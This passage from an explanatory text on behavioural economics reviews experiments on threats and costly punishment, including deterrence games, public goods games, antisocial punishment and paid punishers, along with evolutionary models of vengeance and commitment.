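| $1 | 68% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| $2 | 65% | 75% | 48% | 50% |
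| $3 | 35% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| $4 | 14% | 35% | 23% | 24% |
| $5 | 8% | 25% | 8% | 20% |

The cost of punishing may not explain the whole decline, because the grab is also less unfair when punishing is more expensive. Accepting a grab leaves the players with $19 and $1 in the version where punishing is cheapest, but $15 and $5 where it is most expensive. The punishment rates for the cheap versions with messages are based on few cases, since first players grabbed only 22 times when punishing cost $1.

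Deterring a first player who cares only about average winnings requires a follow-through rate between 53% and 67% in these games, so a rate of 43% is too low. Yet two thirds of the first players who received a threat in the deterrence game shared. One reason is that they expected more punishment than they would have received. Before choosing, first players estimated the chance that a grab would be punished, and their average estimate was 41% in sessions without messages and 60% in sessions with them. Second players in the sessions with messages put their own chance of punishing at 45%. Some first players also shared without any threat, perhaps from fairness or caution.

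The 43% may also understate how many threateners were ready to punish. It pools all five costs, and follow-through was probably more common when punishing cost less. It also covers only the threats that first players defied. If they could tell which threats were weak, the threats they obeyed would have been more likely to be carried out.

Changing partners kept anyone from building a personal reputation, but a session had only seven to ten pairs, so over 20 rounds a second player unknowingly met each first player two or three times on average. Being punished could teach a first player to be more careful with everyone. Across the whole experiment, sharing rose from 41% of games in the first five rounds to 60% in the last five.

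### Do threats make people punish, or do punishers make threats?

Overall, second players punished about 30% of the grabs they faced, whether or not they could send a message first. The simplest explanation is that those who already mean to punish say so, the others write something else, and everyone then acts as they would have without messages. Second players who described themselves in a survey as more willing to punish unfair offers also sent more threats, which fits this explanation.

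A different kind of selection could hide a real effect of threatening. Second players can punish only after a grab, and a convincing threat prevents the grab. If threats work best for the people most determined to punish, the remaining grabs will mostly target less determined people. The overall punishment rate could then stay at 30% even if threatening made people more willing to punish.

The plans that second players reported avoid this problem, because the experimenters asked for them before anyone knew whether the first player would grab. In the deterrence game, the average planned chance of punishing was 38% without messages and 45% with them. The actual punishment rates, weighting the five costs equally, were 37% and 35%. The ten-point gap with messages could have arisen because first players mostly avoided grabbing from people who were going to punish, or because some second players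 overstated their resolve after sending a threat and then backed down.

Dufwenberg and colleagues also compared threats with other messages while controlling for differences between participants, the cost of punishing and the round. The odds of punishment were still about 3.4 times as high after a threat as after other messages. So the difference does not seem to come only from some people being more punitive throughout. But people may have made threats only in rounds when they had already decided to punish. Ruling that out would have required choosing at random who sent a threat, but participants were free to write what they liked.

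Tingley and Walter found a similar pattern in an experiment where one player defends a market against others who may enter it. Costless threats kept opponents out in the early periods, and defenders became more eager to fight after making them.

### Expectations and anger

If threatening does change the threatener, anger is one way it might do so. Dufwenberg and colleagues adapted their frustration model, described earlier, from Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*. In symbols, a player chooses whatever gives the highest value of

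own payoff − θ × *F* × the other player's payoff,

where θ is proneness to anger and *F* is frustration, the expected payoff minus the best one still available (or zero if that is negative).

The expected payoff is what the player expected to win after any message was sent and just before the other player moved. Because a threat can raise that expectation, the game has an equilibrium in which the other player shares after a threat and grabs if there is none, even though the message itself doesn't change anyone's winnings.

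Sharing is always worth $10 more to the second player than accepting a grab. If that player thought the chance of sharing was *s*, and planned to accept otherwise, a grab causes a frustration of 10*s*. Accepting at a cost of punishment *c* leaves the first player with 20 − *c*, so the second player will punish when

θ > *c* / (10*s* × (20 − *c*)).

Raising the cost from $1 to $5 makes the necessary θ more than six times as large, which fits the steep fall in punishment. Higher expectations of sharing make the necessary θ smaller. In the deterrence game, second players on average put the chance of sharing at 31% without messages and 45% with them. At those averages, the necessary θ is about 30% lower with messages.

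Anger could also undermine a threat, because the target may resent it. Suppose the first player expected to grab $19 unpunished, and a threat reduces their best available payoff to $9. A first player whose proneness to anger, θ, is above 9/110 would rather grab and lose everything than let the threatener have $11. That threshold is about fifteen times the one above which a second player who fully expected to share would punish a grab. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that such mutual anger cannot be an equilibrium in pure strategies, because a second player who foresees the defiance isn't frustrated by it and so doesn't carry out the threat.

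The model's distinctive prediction is that a second player who expected sharing will punish a grab more often than one who expected the grab. The grab has already happened when the second player chooses, so someone who cares only about money or a fair division has no reason to consider what they had expected. The data support the prediction, even after controlling for whether the player had sent a threat.

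However, players' reported expectations account for only a little of the link between threatening and punishing. Controlling for them lowered the coefficient on threats from 1.23 to 1.04. Either the reports measure expectations poorly or something besides frustration also motivates punishment, such as a wish to keep one's word. Second players who had mostly sent threats said a grab made them slightly angrier, but these reports are of limited help because they were collected after the whole experiment was over.

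Other tests of the model have had mixed results. According to Dufwenberg and colleagues, Persson found that unexpected losses upset people without changing what they did, a result that fits versions of the model in which people also consider who is to blame. Aina and colleagues found that high expectations led to more punishment in a small ultimatum game, but only when responders decided after seeing the offer. *Promises and Punishment* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) reports a companion experiment that applied the same idea to promises. A promise raises the hearer's expectations, so breaking it should provoke anger, and the results fit that account.

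### Why threateners back down

People seem to keep promises more reliably than they carry out threats. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, tested both with students who each played a single round. A seller could invest 60 Swedish kronor to create 100, and a buyer then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller rejected the proposal, the buyer got nothing and the seller lost the 60. Offering the seller 80 was fair in that each side would gain 20.

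In one set of sessions, sellers could send a message along with their investment. Nine of the 21 who invested threatened to reject any offer below a stated amount. Four of them were offered at least that amount and five were offered less. Only one of those five carried out the threat, rejecting an even split of the 100. Another had threatened to refuse anything under 80 but accepted 30. In other sessions, the buyer could send a message before the seller decided whether to invest. All ten buyers who made explicit promises and received an investment kept their promises.

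Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by supposing that people dislike both inequality and breaking their word. Both motives give a buyer who has promised a fair offer reason to keep the promise, but they can conflict for a seller who has threatened to reject an unfair one. If the seller accepts 50 kronor, the seller is down 10 and the buyer is up 50, a gap of 60. If the seller rejects it, the seller is down 60 and the buyer is at zero, also a gap of 60. The seller would therefore give up 50 kronor without reducing the inequality.

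Their model makes this precise. Let α be the strength of the seller's dislike of being behind and *l* the psychological cost, in kronor, of not carrying out a threat. The highest offer that the seller can credibly threaten to reject is

(*l* + 100α) / (1 + 2α),

up to the fair offer of 80. A seller who doesn't mind inequality, with α equal to zero, can make a credible threat to reject anything below *l*. For such a seller, each extra krona of reluctance to back down raises the limit by one krona. At α = 4, the highest value they consider, it raises the limit by only a ninth of a krona. As α grows, the limit approaches 50, well short of a fair offer.

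In the deterrence game, by contrast, punishing removes the inequality. After a grab that leaves one player with 17 dollars and the other with 3, punishing leaves both with zero. A dislike of inequality would therefore strengthen the threat, which may partly explain why the Virginia participants followed through more often. But one seller in five following through is very weak evidence that sellers do so less often. If each of the five sellers had a 43% chance of carrying out the threat, one or none would do so about 29% of the time.

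People also threaten more than they deliver when they can choose how severe to be. In *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013) put participants in groups of four for 20 periods. Each period, participants received 20 tokens, which they could keep or contribute to a fund that paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Contributing benefited the group but cost the contributor more than it returned to them. Members then saw the others' contributions and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. In the main version, each point cost the punisher one token and the target two.

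In some groups, members first had to make a non-binding announcement of how many punishment points they would assign for every possible contribution. For contributions 14 to 20 tokens below the average of the others, members threatened 8.03 points on average but assigned only 3.92. Still, members who had threatened more severely also punished more severely. Average contributions were 18.2 tokens with threats and 16.1 without, although the difference was borderline significant.

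Members of these groups could bluff safely because each saw only the total of the others' threats, not how they punished anyone else. In another version, members could see when someone had punished others less than threatened, and could then assign additional punishment points. They punished empty threats, which suggests that they regarded backing down as a kind of misconduct. Members who were punished for bluffing made smaller threats in the next period. Threats were closer to actual punishments in this version, mainly because the threats were milder. Average contributions were 16.0, about the same as when nobody could threaten.

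### Deciding in advance and deciding in the moment

In the strategy method, experimenters ask a responder to state in advance what they would do after each possible move, then carry out the answer that applies. Brandts and Charness reviewed 29 comparisons of this method with the usual procedure, in which people respond after seeing the other player's move. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine were mixed. But in all five comparisons that allowed people to punish or reject, people did so more when they responded after seeing the other player's move. If the method made no difference, the chance of all five showing this result would be 1 in 32.

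Experiments by Brandts and Charness themselves, Brosig and colleagues, Güth and colleagues, and Oxoby and McLeish give these rates:

| What the responder could punish or reject | Decided in the moment | Decided in advance |
|---|---|---|
| An unfavourable choice after a deceptive message | 56% | 28% |
| An unfavourable choice after an honest message | 27% | 12% |
| A selfish choice, when punishing was cheap | 42% | 0% |
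| An unequal ultimatum proposal | 44% | 30% |
| An offer of 2 out of 10 | 100% | 61% |

In the fifth comparison, by Falk and colleagues, cooperators punished defectors nearly twice as much in the moment as when they chose in advance. Brosig and colleagues found no difference when punishing was expensive, perhaps because hardly anyone punished under either procedure. Chen and Schonger's *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* gives a more general reason to be cautious about advance choices. A decision about one situation can affect how much people value the outcomes of another, so asking for all the decisions together may change them.

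The usual theory of commitment describes the opposite problem, in which an agent first wants to be bound to punish but later prefers to back down. One likely reason for the difference is that the first mover in these experiments doesn't see the responder's advance choice, so the choice cannot deter anyone and can only lose the responder money. Announced threats are meant to deter, and people in the groups studied by Masclet and colleagues announced much more punishment than they inflicted.

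How people are asked to state an advance choice also affects how tough it is. Blount and Bazerman asked some responders in a $10 ultimatum game to name the smallest amount they would accept, and the average answer was $4.00. Others decided whether to accept each of a series of specific offers, and their choices implied an average minimum of $2.33. A threat usually names a limit, but the threatener eventually has to respond to a specific offer.

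Schotter and colleagues found another effect of presentation. In a simple two-stage game, people were much more likely to use or fear an empty threat when they saw the game as a table of strategies than when they saw it as a sequence of moves. The table makes it natural to choose a whole plan at once, while the sequence draws attention to the moment when someone would have to carry out the threat. The effect weakened or disappeared in more complicated games.

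## Does costly punishment leave groups better off?

Many people will give up some of their own earnings to punish others, but their groups do not necessarily gain from it. Punishment reduces the punisher's earnings and usually reduces the target's by more. The group gains only if the prospect of punishment improves people's behaviour enough to make up for both losses.

Economists usually use the public goods game to test whether costly punishment leaves groups better off, and Masclet and colleagues used it to study announced punishments. The group earns most when everyone contributes to a shared fund, but each member earns more by keeping their own money. A free rider contributes little but still collects a share of the fund.

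### A round with numbers

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used the same basic amounts as Masclet and colleagues: four members with 20 tokens each, and 0.4 tokens to every member for each token contributed. But each token spent on punishment took three from the target instead of two. These are some of the ways a round can go:

| Course of the round | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
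|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one keeps 20 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The same, and each contributor spends 2 on punishment | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

The free rider gains 12 tokens by not contributing. The punishment takes away 18, which leaves the free rider worse off than if they had contributed, but it also leaves the group 24 tokens poorer. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group earns 12 more per round and makes up the loss in two rounds. Punishment looks better if the other three would otherwise have stopped contributing too. The group would then have earned only 80 tokens a round, so one round of full cooperation would earn it 48 more, twice the loss from the punishment.

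People can also free-ride on punishment. Each contributor would still rather leave the punishing to the other two, because they would save 2 tokens and still earn 8 more per round if the free rider starts contributing.

### Why earnings rise later than contributions

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 people play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together. Others changed members every round, so a punisher was very unlikely to benefit if the target's behaviour improved. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the final round. With it, 82.5% of people in stable groups contributed everything in the final round, even though punishment then could not influence later rounds. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, reports that average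 contributions in changing groups were 11.5 tokens out of 20 with punishment and 3.7 without. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter again found that cooperation flourished with punishment and broke down without it, and they attributed the punishment to anger and similar emotions towards free riders.

Higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reviewed eight earlier experiments and found that punishment had lowered average earnings in four, including Fehr and Gächter's of 2002, and had made no significant difference in three. In the eighth, Nikiforakis and Normann varied how much each punishment took from its target. Groups earned more when it took a lot, but below a certain threshold punishment couldn't stop contributions from falling. In the round above, contributors can cancel the free rider's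 gain by spending 4 tokens between them, but they would have to spend 12 if each token took only one from the target.

Most of these experiments lasted only about ten rounds. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that this was too short, so *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Each group had three members who stayed together (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017, *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*). Over 50 rounds, groups with punishment earned much more than groups without it. Contributions were higher, and members needed to punish less. Gächter's explanation, in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, was that "punishment just works as a threat" once free riders know that punishers are present. Schelling saw the same benefit in a threat that never has to be carried out, but here the group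 first has to pay for some actual punishment.

*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a similar pattern. Groups that could punish earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval, but their earnings then rose steadily. How long punishment takes to pay for itself probably depends on its cost, as *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* points out, since a cheaper or more effective method can do so sooner.

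Dreber and colleagues tested costly punishment in a game that left little time to recover its cost. They had 104 people from Boston-area colleges play repeatedly in pairs. In each round, a player could cooperate, defect or punish. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner, and punishing cost 1 unit and made the partner lose 4. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so the expected length was four rounds.

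The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices in the 2-unit version and from 43% to 60% in the 3-unit version. Average earnings did not change significantly. People who punished more earned less, and in the 2-unit version the five highest earners never punished. After a partner defected, high earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish, so the difference in earnings was not simply due to punishers meeting worse partners.

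The payoffs help explain why. In the 2-unit version, punishing a defector instead of defecting in return leaves the pair 5 units poorer. Mutual cooperation earns the pair 2 units per round, and three rounds remain on average, so even a punishment that made both players cooperate from then on would gain them only 6 units to offset the loss of 5. Punishment usually failed to restore cooperation, and some targets punished back.

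### Retaliation

Fehr and Gächter's participants had no direct way to punish their punishers. Nikiforakis added a stage in which people learned who had punished them and could pay to retaliate. In groups whose members changed every round, contributions averaged 4.6 out of 20 tokens with punishment and retaliation, compared with 3.8 without either. In a separate session at the same university, with punishment but no retaliation, they averaged 10.4, compared with 6.9 without punishment.

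These figures come from an early draft and small samples. Only 24 people played the version with retaliation in changing groups, and contributions rose from 4.0 to 6.8 in one of their two sessions and fell from 3.6 to 2.5 in the other. But contributions also declined over time in groups that stayed together. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reaches the same conclusion. Cooperators who might face retaliation are less willing to punish free riders, cooperation breaks down, and groups earn less than with no punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis therefore question whether the gains over 50 rounds would remain if people had more ways to punish, including retaliation.

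### Punishing the people who contribute

People can take revenge even without knowing who punished them. Herrmann and colleagues ran the four-person game described above with 1,120 students in 16 cities, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and never told participants who had punished them. Someone who had just been punished could still guess that the heaviest contributors were responsible. Overall, people who received more punishment in one round spent more in the next on punishing those who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment.

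It was rare in some cities, while in others people punished high contributors as harshly as free riders. The effect of punishment on contributions varied just as widely. These are the averages, out of 20 tokens, in nine of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
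| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions. The more antisocial punishment a city's participants used, the less they contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90. One likely reason is that antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute. A member gains 12 tokens by free riding in the round above, so contributing pays better only if the fine for free riding exceeds 12. If contributors also expect to lose 6 tokens to punishment, that fine has to exceed 18.

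Besides revenge, some people may punish generous members because they resent looking bad next to them, and others because they want to earn more than everyone else. Someone who punishes a member for giving the same amount as they did may be trying to get that member to give more. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These are correlations among groups of students, so they don't establish that weak institutions cause antisocial punishment.

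### Enforcing a wasteful norm

Punishment that accurately targets people who break a norm can still harm the group if the norm is harmful. Abbink and colleagues tested this by making contributions useless or wasteful. In the useless version, each token contributed paid 0.25 tokens to each of the four members, so the group broke even. In the wasteful version, it paid 0.2 tokens to each, so the group lost a fifth of what it contributed. The 232 participants played 20 rounds and could contribute up to 20 tokens in each.

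In the useless version, members contributed an average of 5.6 tokens per round with punishment and 1.6 without. In the wasteful version, they contributed 3.4 and 0.7. The extra 2.7 tokens per round cost each member 10.8 tokens over the whole game, before counting the cost of punishment. High contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it, as in groups where contributing is useful.

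Members could not tell who had punished them earlier, so retaliation is an unlikely explanation. Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions for the wasteful version to another 115 people and rewarded them for correctly guessing how most others would judge each possible contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was best for the group. Some of these people also saw a record of earlier play, and those who saw more punishment tended to judge contributing nothing more harshly. Punishment may therefore help maintain a norm as well as enforce it.

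Punishment supported the wasteful norm less strongly than it often supports a useful one. Contributions of 3.4 tokens out of 20 are well below the levels in most of the 16 cities, so people seem to have taken the waste into account somewhat. But a member who punished only when it immediately raised the group's earnings would never punish, since every punishment lowers those earnings at first. Following a rule rigidly can therefore help a group that has a good norm, but it can also keep a group from abandoning a bad one.

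### Paying the punisher

Paying people to punish could overcome their reluctance to bear the cost, but it can also make others less cooperative, as Alam and Rai (2025) found in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*. In their basic experiment, 950 Americans each received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with another person. Some knew that a third person could take $5 or $10 from them whether or not they split the money, and some of these also knew that the third person would get a bonus for doing so. About 58% split the money when there was no punisher, 59% when the punisher was unpaid, and 49% when the punisher was paid.

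A repeated version with 668 people suggests that changes in the punishers' behaviour don't explain the fall in sharing. When punishers received 5 cents for each punishment, they punished 72% of selfish choices, up from 51% without payment, and 23% of equal splits, up from 8%. The gap between these rates grew from 43 to 49 percentage points, so payment slightly strengthened the financial incentive to share. But sharing fell in the first round with a paid punisher, before anyone had experienced the punishment, and stayed low.

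Alam and Rai argue that paying people to punish obscures what their punishment means. Someone facing a paid punisher cannot tell whether the punisher objects to selfishness or just wants the bonus, so they cannot count on being safe if they share. Every threat depends on people trusting that they will be spared if they comply. Payment also seems to change what people think is expected of them. Of those who imagined playing with a paid punisher, 72% thought the game was about making money rather than reaching a fair outcome, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one.

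Experience with fair punishment only partly restored sharing. In another experiment, a computer always punished selfish choices and never punished sharing. Over eight rounds, sharing increased with both kinds of punisher, but the gap in sharing between them remained. A clear rule worked better than experience. When the instructions let punishers take money only from people who had kept everything, sharing rose overall, and it rose most when the punisher was paid.

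The recipients, who stood to benefit from sharing, did not foresee the problem. When Alam and Rai let 399 of them choose their conditions, 43% chose a paid punisher, 33% chose no punisher and 25% chose an unpaid one. Those who chose a paid punisher able to take $10 could expect to receive $4.73, compared with $5.84 with no punisher. All the participants were American and the stakes were small, but Alam and Rai replicated the basic result in a public goods game. Similarly, a supplier might doubt that delivering on time would be enough to avoid late fees if the buyer makes money from them.

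### Leaving punishment to an institution

Groups can also pay for an institution to punish on their behalf. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, compared this with peer punishment, where members punish one another directly. In groups of five, each member could contribute €0.50 to a fund that the experimenters multiplied by 3.1. Under peer punishment, members saw the contributions and could then pay €0.50 for each person they wanted to punish, who lost €1. Under pool punishment, members chose whether to pay a €0.50 tax before knowing whether anyone would free-ride. Every free rider then lost €1 for each member who had paid.

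Few members paid the tax when they could leave it to others. After ten rounds, the rules changed so that people who contributed but didn't help punish received the same fine as free riders. When both systems were available under the new rules, most members of a group paid the tax in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared. If the other four members are paying, a member who stops paying saves €0.50 but loses €4.

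This stability was expensive. When everyone contributes and nobody punishes, each member earns €1.05 per round. If everyone also pays the tax, each earns €0.55, even when there is nobody to punish. Under the new rules, groups with only pool punishment averaged about €0.51, whereas the highest average with peer punishment was €0.79. Traulsen and colleagues made the institution costly to see whether people would choose a stable system over an efficient one, so their results are not evidence that institutions must cost this much.

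Institutions have advantages that this experiment did not measure. They are harder to retaliate against than a neighbour, and Herrmann and colleagues see the damage from antisocial punishment as a further reason why modern societies leave punishment to the state. But an institution can develop a financial interest in punishing. Alam and Rai cite bonuses for meeting arrest or ticket quotas, and note that someone then has to make sure the authorities behave legitimately.

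### When punishment helps

The largest experiment on these questions found that the effect of punishment on earnings depends heavily on the setting. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the public goods game on 7,100 people, in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed. It measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes fully. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave showed a smaller loss, from 0.72 to 0.68, which was borderline significant. In some settings, though, punishment raised earnings from 0.56 to 0.80, while in others it lowered them from 0.78 to 0.44.

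Punishment worked better when group members could talk to one another, and whether they could was by far the best predictor of the result. Talking may let a group agree on what it expects and coordinate its punishments. Punishment also worked better when members could reward each other. The amount each punishment took from its target, relative to its cost to the punisher, barely predicted earnings, which is surprising given what Nikiforakis and Normann found. Alsobay and colleagues caution that this result may come from a flaw in their statistical model.

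In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, longer games made punishment more beneficial only when group members could talk. But Gächter, Renner and Sefton found that punishment brought long-run gains even when members couldn't talk. Their longer game had 50 rounds, while none of Alsobay and colleagues' games had more than 30, so groups that can't talk may need more time. A long game gives a group the chance to recover the cost of punishment but doesn't ensure that it will.

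The evidence on the other conditions varies in strength. There is good reason to think that punishment works better without retaliation or payment, because experimenters introduced both deliberately. The evidence for accurate targeting comes partly from comparisons between cities and partly from the experiment in which sharing rose once punishers could act only against selfish choices. A shared norm helps people understand what a punishment is for, but the group benefits only if the behavior it requires is useful.

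People also find it hard to predict how these conditions interact. Alsobay and colleagues asked 500 members of the public and 53 academics to forecast how well groups with punishment would do in 20 new settings. The academics did no better than the public, and the statistical model outperformed all 553 forecasters.

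## Why would evolution favour people who punish at a cost?

Someone who gives up resources to punish a cheat ends up with less than an equally honest neighbour who leaves the punishing to others. In evolutionary theory, fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves. If material success raises fitness, or if people copy neighbours who do well, punishers should gradually disappear, a problem that *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) also raises.

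The usual explanations of cooperation solve only part of this puzzle. Kin selection explains sacrifices for relatives, who share the helper's genes, but people also punish strangers. Repeated dealings can make punishment profitable, as they did for the chain store, but people punish even in experiments where they don't expect to meet again. They may be following a habit that evolved when most encounters were repeated. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt this in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021), because people in experiments adjust their cooperation quite accurately to the chance of another round. Other apes also live among relatives and deal with one another repeatedly, yet chimpanzees, unlike people, don't reject unfair offers.

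### Anger as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank proposed that some emotions evolved because they bind people to acts they would otherwise avoid. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) argues that being known to blush is a great advantage in situations that require trust, even though a blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar. Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, applies the idea to anger. According to the summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), anger prompts people to punish a cheat no matter how much they lose by it, when calm calculation would lead them to let the matter go. Schelling had already noticed that a vengeful disposition makes threats believable, and Frank offers an explanation of why people have one.

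Akdeniz and van Veelen separate two effects on fitness. Carrying out a punishment lowers the punisher's fitness, but being known as someone who would punish can raise it, because others then have a reason to treat that person better. If the second effect is larger, the disposition to punish can spread even among unrelated people who meet only once. The punisher benefits from this disposition, so the punishment need not be a sacrifice for the group.

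*Emotions as strategic signals* criticises Frank's theory by tying it to Gauthier's view that rational agents act on dispositions they benefit from having, a view that has drawn severe criticism. But the evolutionary explanation can hold even if Gauthier is wrong. Parfit held that a disposition can be worth acquiring even when acting on it is irrational, and natural selection could favour such a disposition as long as it benefits its bearers on average.

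### How well others must detect the commitment

Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game can split a pie of 10 either 5–5 or 8–2. A responder who will accept anything gets 2. Another responder is committed to rejecting 2. With probability *r*, the proposer detects the commitment and offers 5, because insisting on 8 would leave the proposer with nothing. Otherwise the proposer offers 2, and the responder rejects it and gets 0. The committed responder averages 5*r*, so commitment spreads only if 5*r* is more than 2, or *r* is more than 0.4.

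If *r* is zero, a committed responder loses 2 every time. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that many experiments put people in this position, since participants cannot learn who is disposed to punish. Researchers can then see what punishers lose through this disposition but not what they gain from it. They may call the punishment altruistic because the only people who visibly gain are those the offender meets later.

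The 0.4 figure assumes that proposers never mistake an uncommitted responder for a committed one. If they do so with probability *f*, the uncommitted responder gets 5 on those occasions and averages 2 + 3*f*. Commitment then spreads only if

5*r* > 2 + 3*f*.

Detecting commitment better than chance may therefore not be enough. If proposers recognize 60% of committed responders but also see commitment in 40% of the others, committed responders earn 3.0 on average and the others earn 3.2. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reports a similar problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants predicted one another's choices better than chance, yet selfish people earned more than those who cooperated if they expected cooperation in return.

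Some evidence suggests that people can detect a disposition to punish. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe a study in which people saw only photographs taken before an ultimatum experiment, and guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, when proposers could see which offers a responder had previously accepted or rejected, responders demanded more, partly to look tougher than they were. They also rejected some low offers when nobody could see their record, so at least some of the toughness was real.

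Facial expressions can make a threat more credible too. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an online ultimatum game over one dollar. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder sent a written demand and a short video. When the responder demanded 70%, proposers offered more if the video showed an angry face rather than a neutral one. When the demand was for 50%, which was believable anyway, the expression made no difference. This suggests that anger works by making doubtful threats believable. But the responder was an actress trained to show the expressions, so a convincing angry face does not require a real commitment.

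### Models of vengeance

Friedman and Singh study vengeance in a game of trust. One player, the truster, can stay out, which gives both players 0, or trust a partner. If the partner cooperates, both get 1. If the partner cheats, the partner gets 2 and the truster loses 1, but the truster can then take revenge. Each unit of harm lowers the truster's own payoff by *c*, and a cheated truster gets satisfaction of *v* × ln *h* from doing harm *h*, where *v* measures vengefulness. Satisfaction minus this loss is greatest when *h* = *v*/*c*, so a cheated truster gives up *v* to take revenge. Cheating brings the partner 1 more than cooperating, so a partner who expects revenge does better by cooperating when *v* is greater than *c*.

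An earlier draft, *Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2006), gives a numerical example. Causing one unit of harm costs 0.5, and vengeful trusters spend 2 on revenge while the others spend nothing. Partners misjudge which type they are facing 10% of the time. Players also make the wrong move by accident 5% of the time, so vengeful people sometimes have to take revenge even when their partners meant to cooperate. The average payoffs depend on how many trusters are vengeful:

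| Share of trusters who are vengeful | How partners behave | Vengeful trusters get | Unvengeful trusters get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Cooperate only with those who look vengeful | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| 13.6% to 75% | Sometimes also cooperate with those who look mild | 0.665 | 0 |
| Above 75% | Cooperate with everyone | 0.760 | 0.855 |

Vengeful trusters do better than unvengeful ones until they make up 75% of the population. Above that, partners are so likely to meet a vengeful truster that they cooperate with everybody, and unvengeful trusters get the same protection without the losses that come from taking revenge. Selection therefore pushes the share of vengeful trusters towards 75% from both sides. At 75%, the two types do equally well if partners cheat about 8% of the trusters who look unvengeful. So people who don't punish can benefit from those who do without driving them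 out.

Friedman and Singh also allow the strength of vengefulness to evolve. They find just two long-run outcomes over a wide range of conditions. In one, vengeful and unvengeful people coexist and both gain from trust. In the other, nobody is vengeful, and trusters stay out because their partners would cheat. In the model, vengeance can survive once it is common enough, but a population without it may never acquire it.

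The difficulty is that a little vengefulness is worse than none. A truster with *v* below *c* pays for revenge that is too weak to deter anyone. Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, suggest that repeated dealings helped people past this threshold. Let δ be the weight a partner gives to the next encounter, allowing for the chance that it never happens. If cheating would end the relationship, a partner cooperates when

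δ > (*c* − *v*) / (2*c* − *v*).

δ must exceed 1/2 with no vengefulness, but only 1/3 with half the vengefulness needed to deter a stranger. Mild vengefulness can then bring a net benefit within a small group, and over time become strong enough to deter outsiders as well.

### Bluffers and mimics

A responder who only looked committed would do even better. In the pie example, a bluffer who looks exactly like a committed responder gets 5 whenever the proposer is convinced, and accepts 2 otherwise.

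| Responder | Proposer expects 2 to be rejected | Proposer expects 2 to be accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 5 | 0 | 5*r* |
| Bluffer | 5 | 2 | 2 + 3*r* |
| Openly uncommitted | – | 2 | 2 |

Bluffers do better than committed responders unless looking committed convinces every proposer. But as bluffers become more common, looking committed becomes less convincing. A proposer who insists on 8 gets it from every bluffer, so offering 5 is worthwhile only while more than three eighths of the people who look committed really are. If the share falls below that, proposers start insisting on 8, and committed responders refuse and get nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that neither universal commitment nor its complete absence is stable, and they expect an endless contest between proposers, committed responders and bluffers.

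Friedman and Singh compare this to butterflies. Monarch butterflies taste bad because they feed on toxic milkweed, and birds learn to avoid their bright markings. On the traditional account, the Viceroy butterfly has evolved almost identical markings without having to eat milkweed. Viceroys do best while they are rare, because once they are common, hungry birds find it worth tasting both kinds. Friedman and Singh note that the field evidence is inconclusive, and Viceroys may have become distasteful too.

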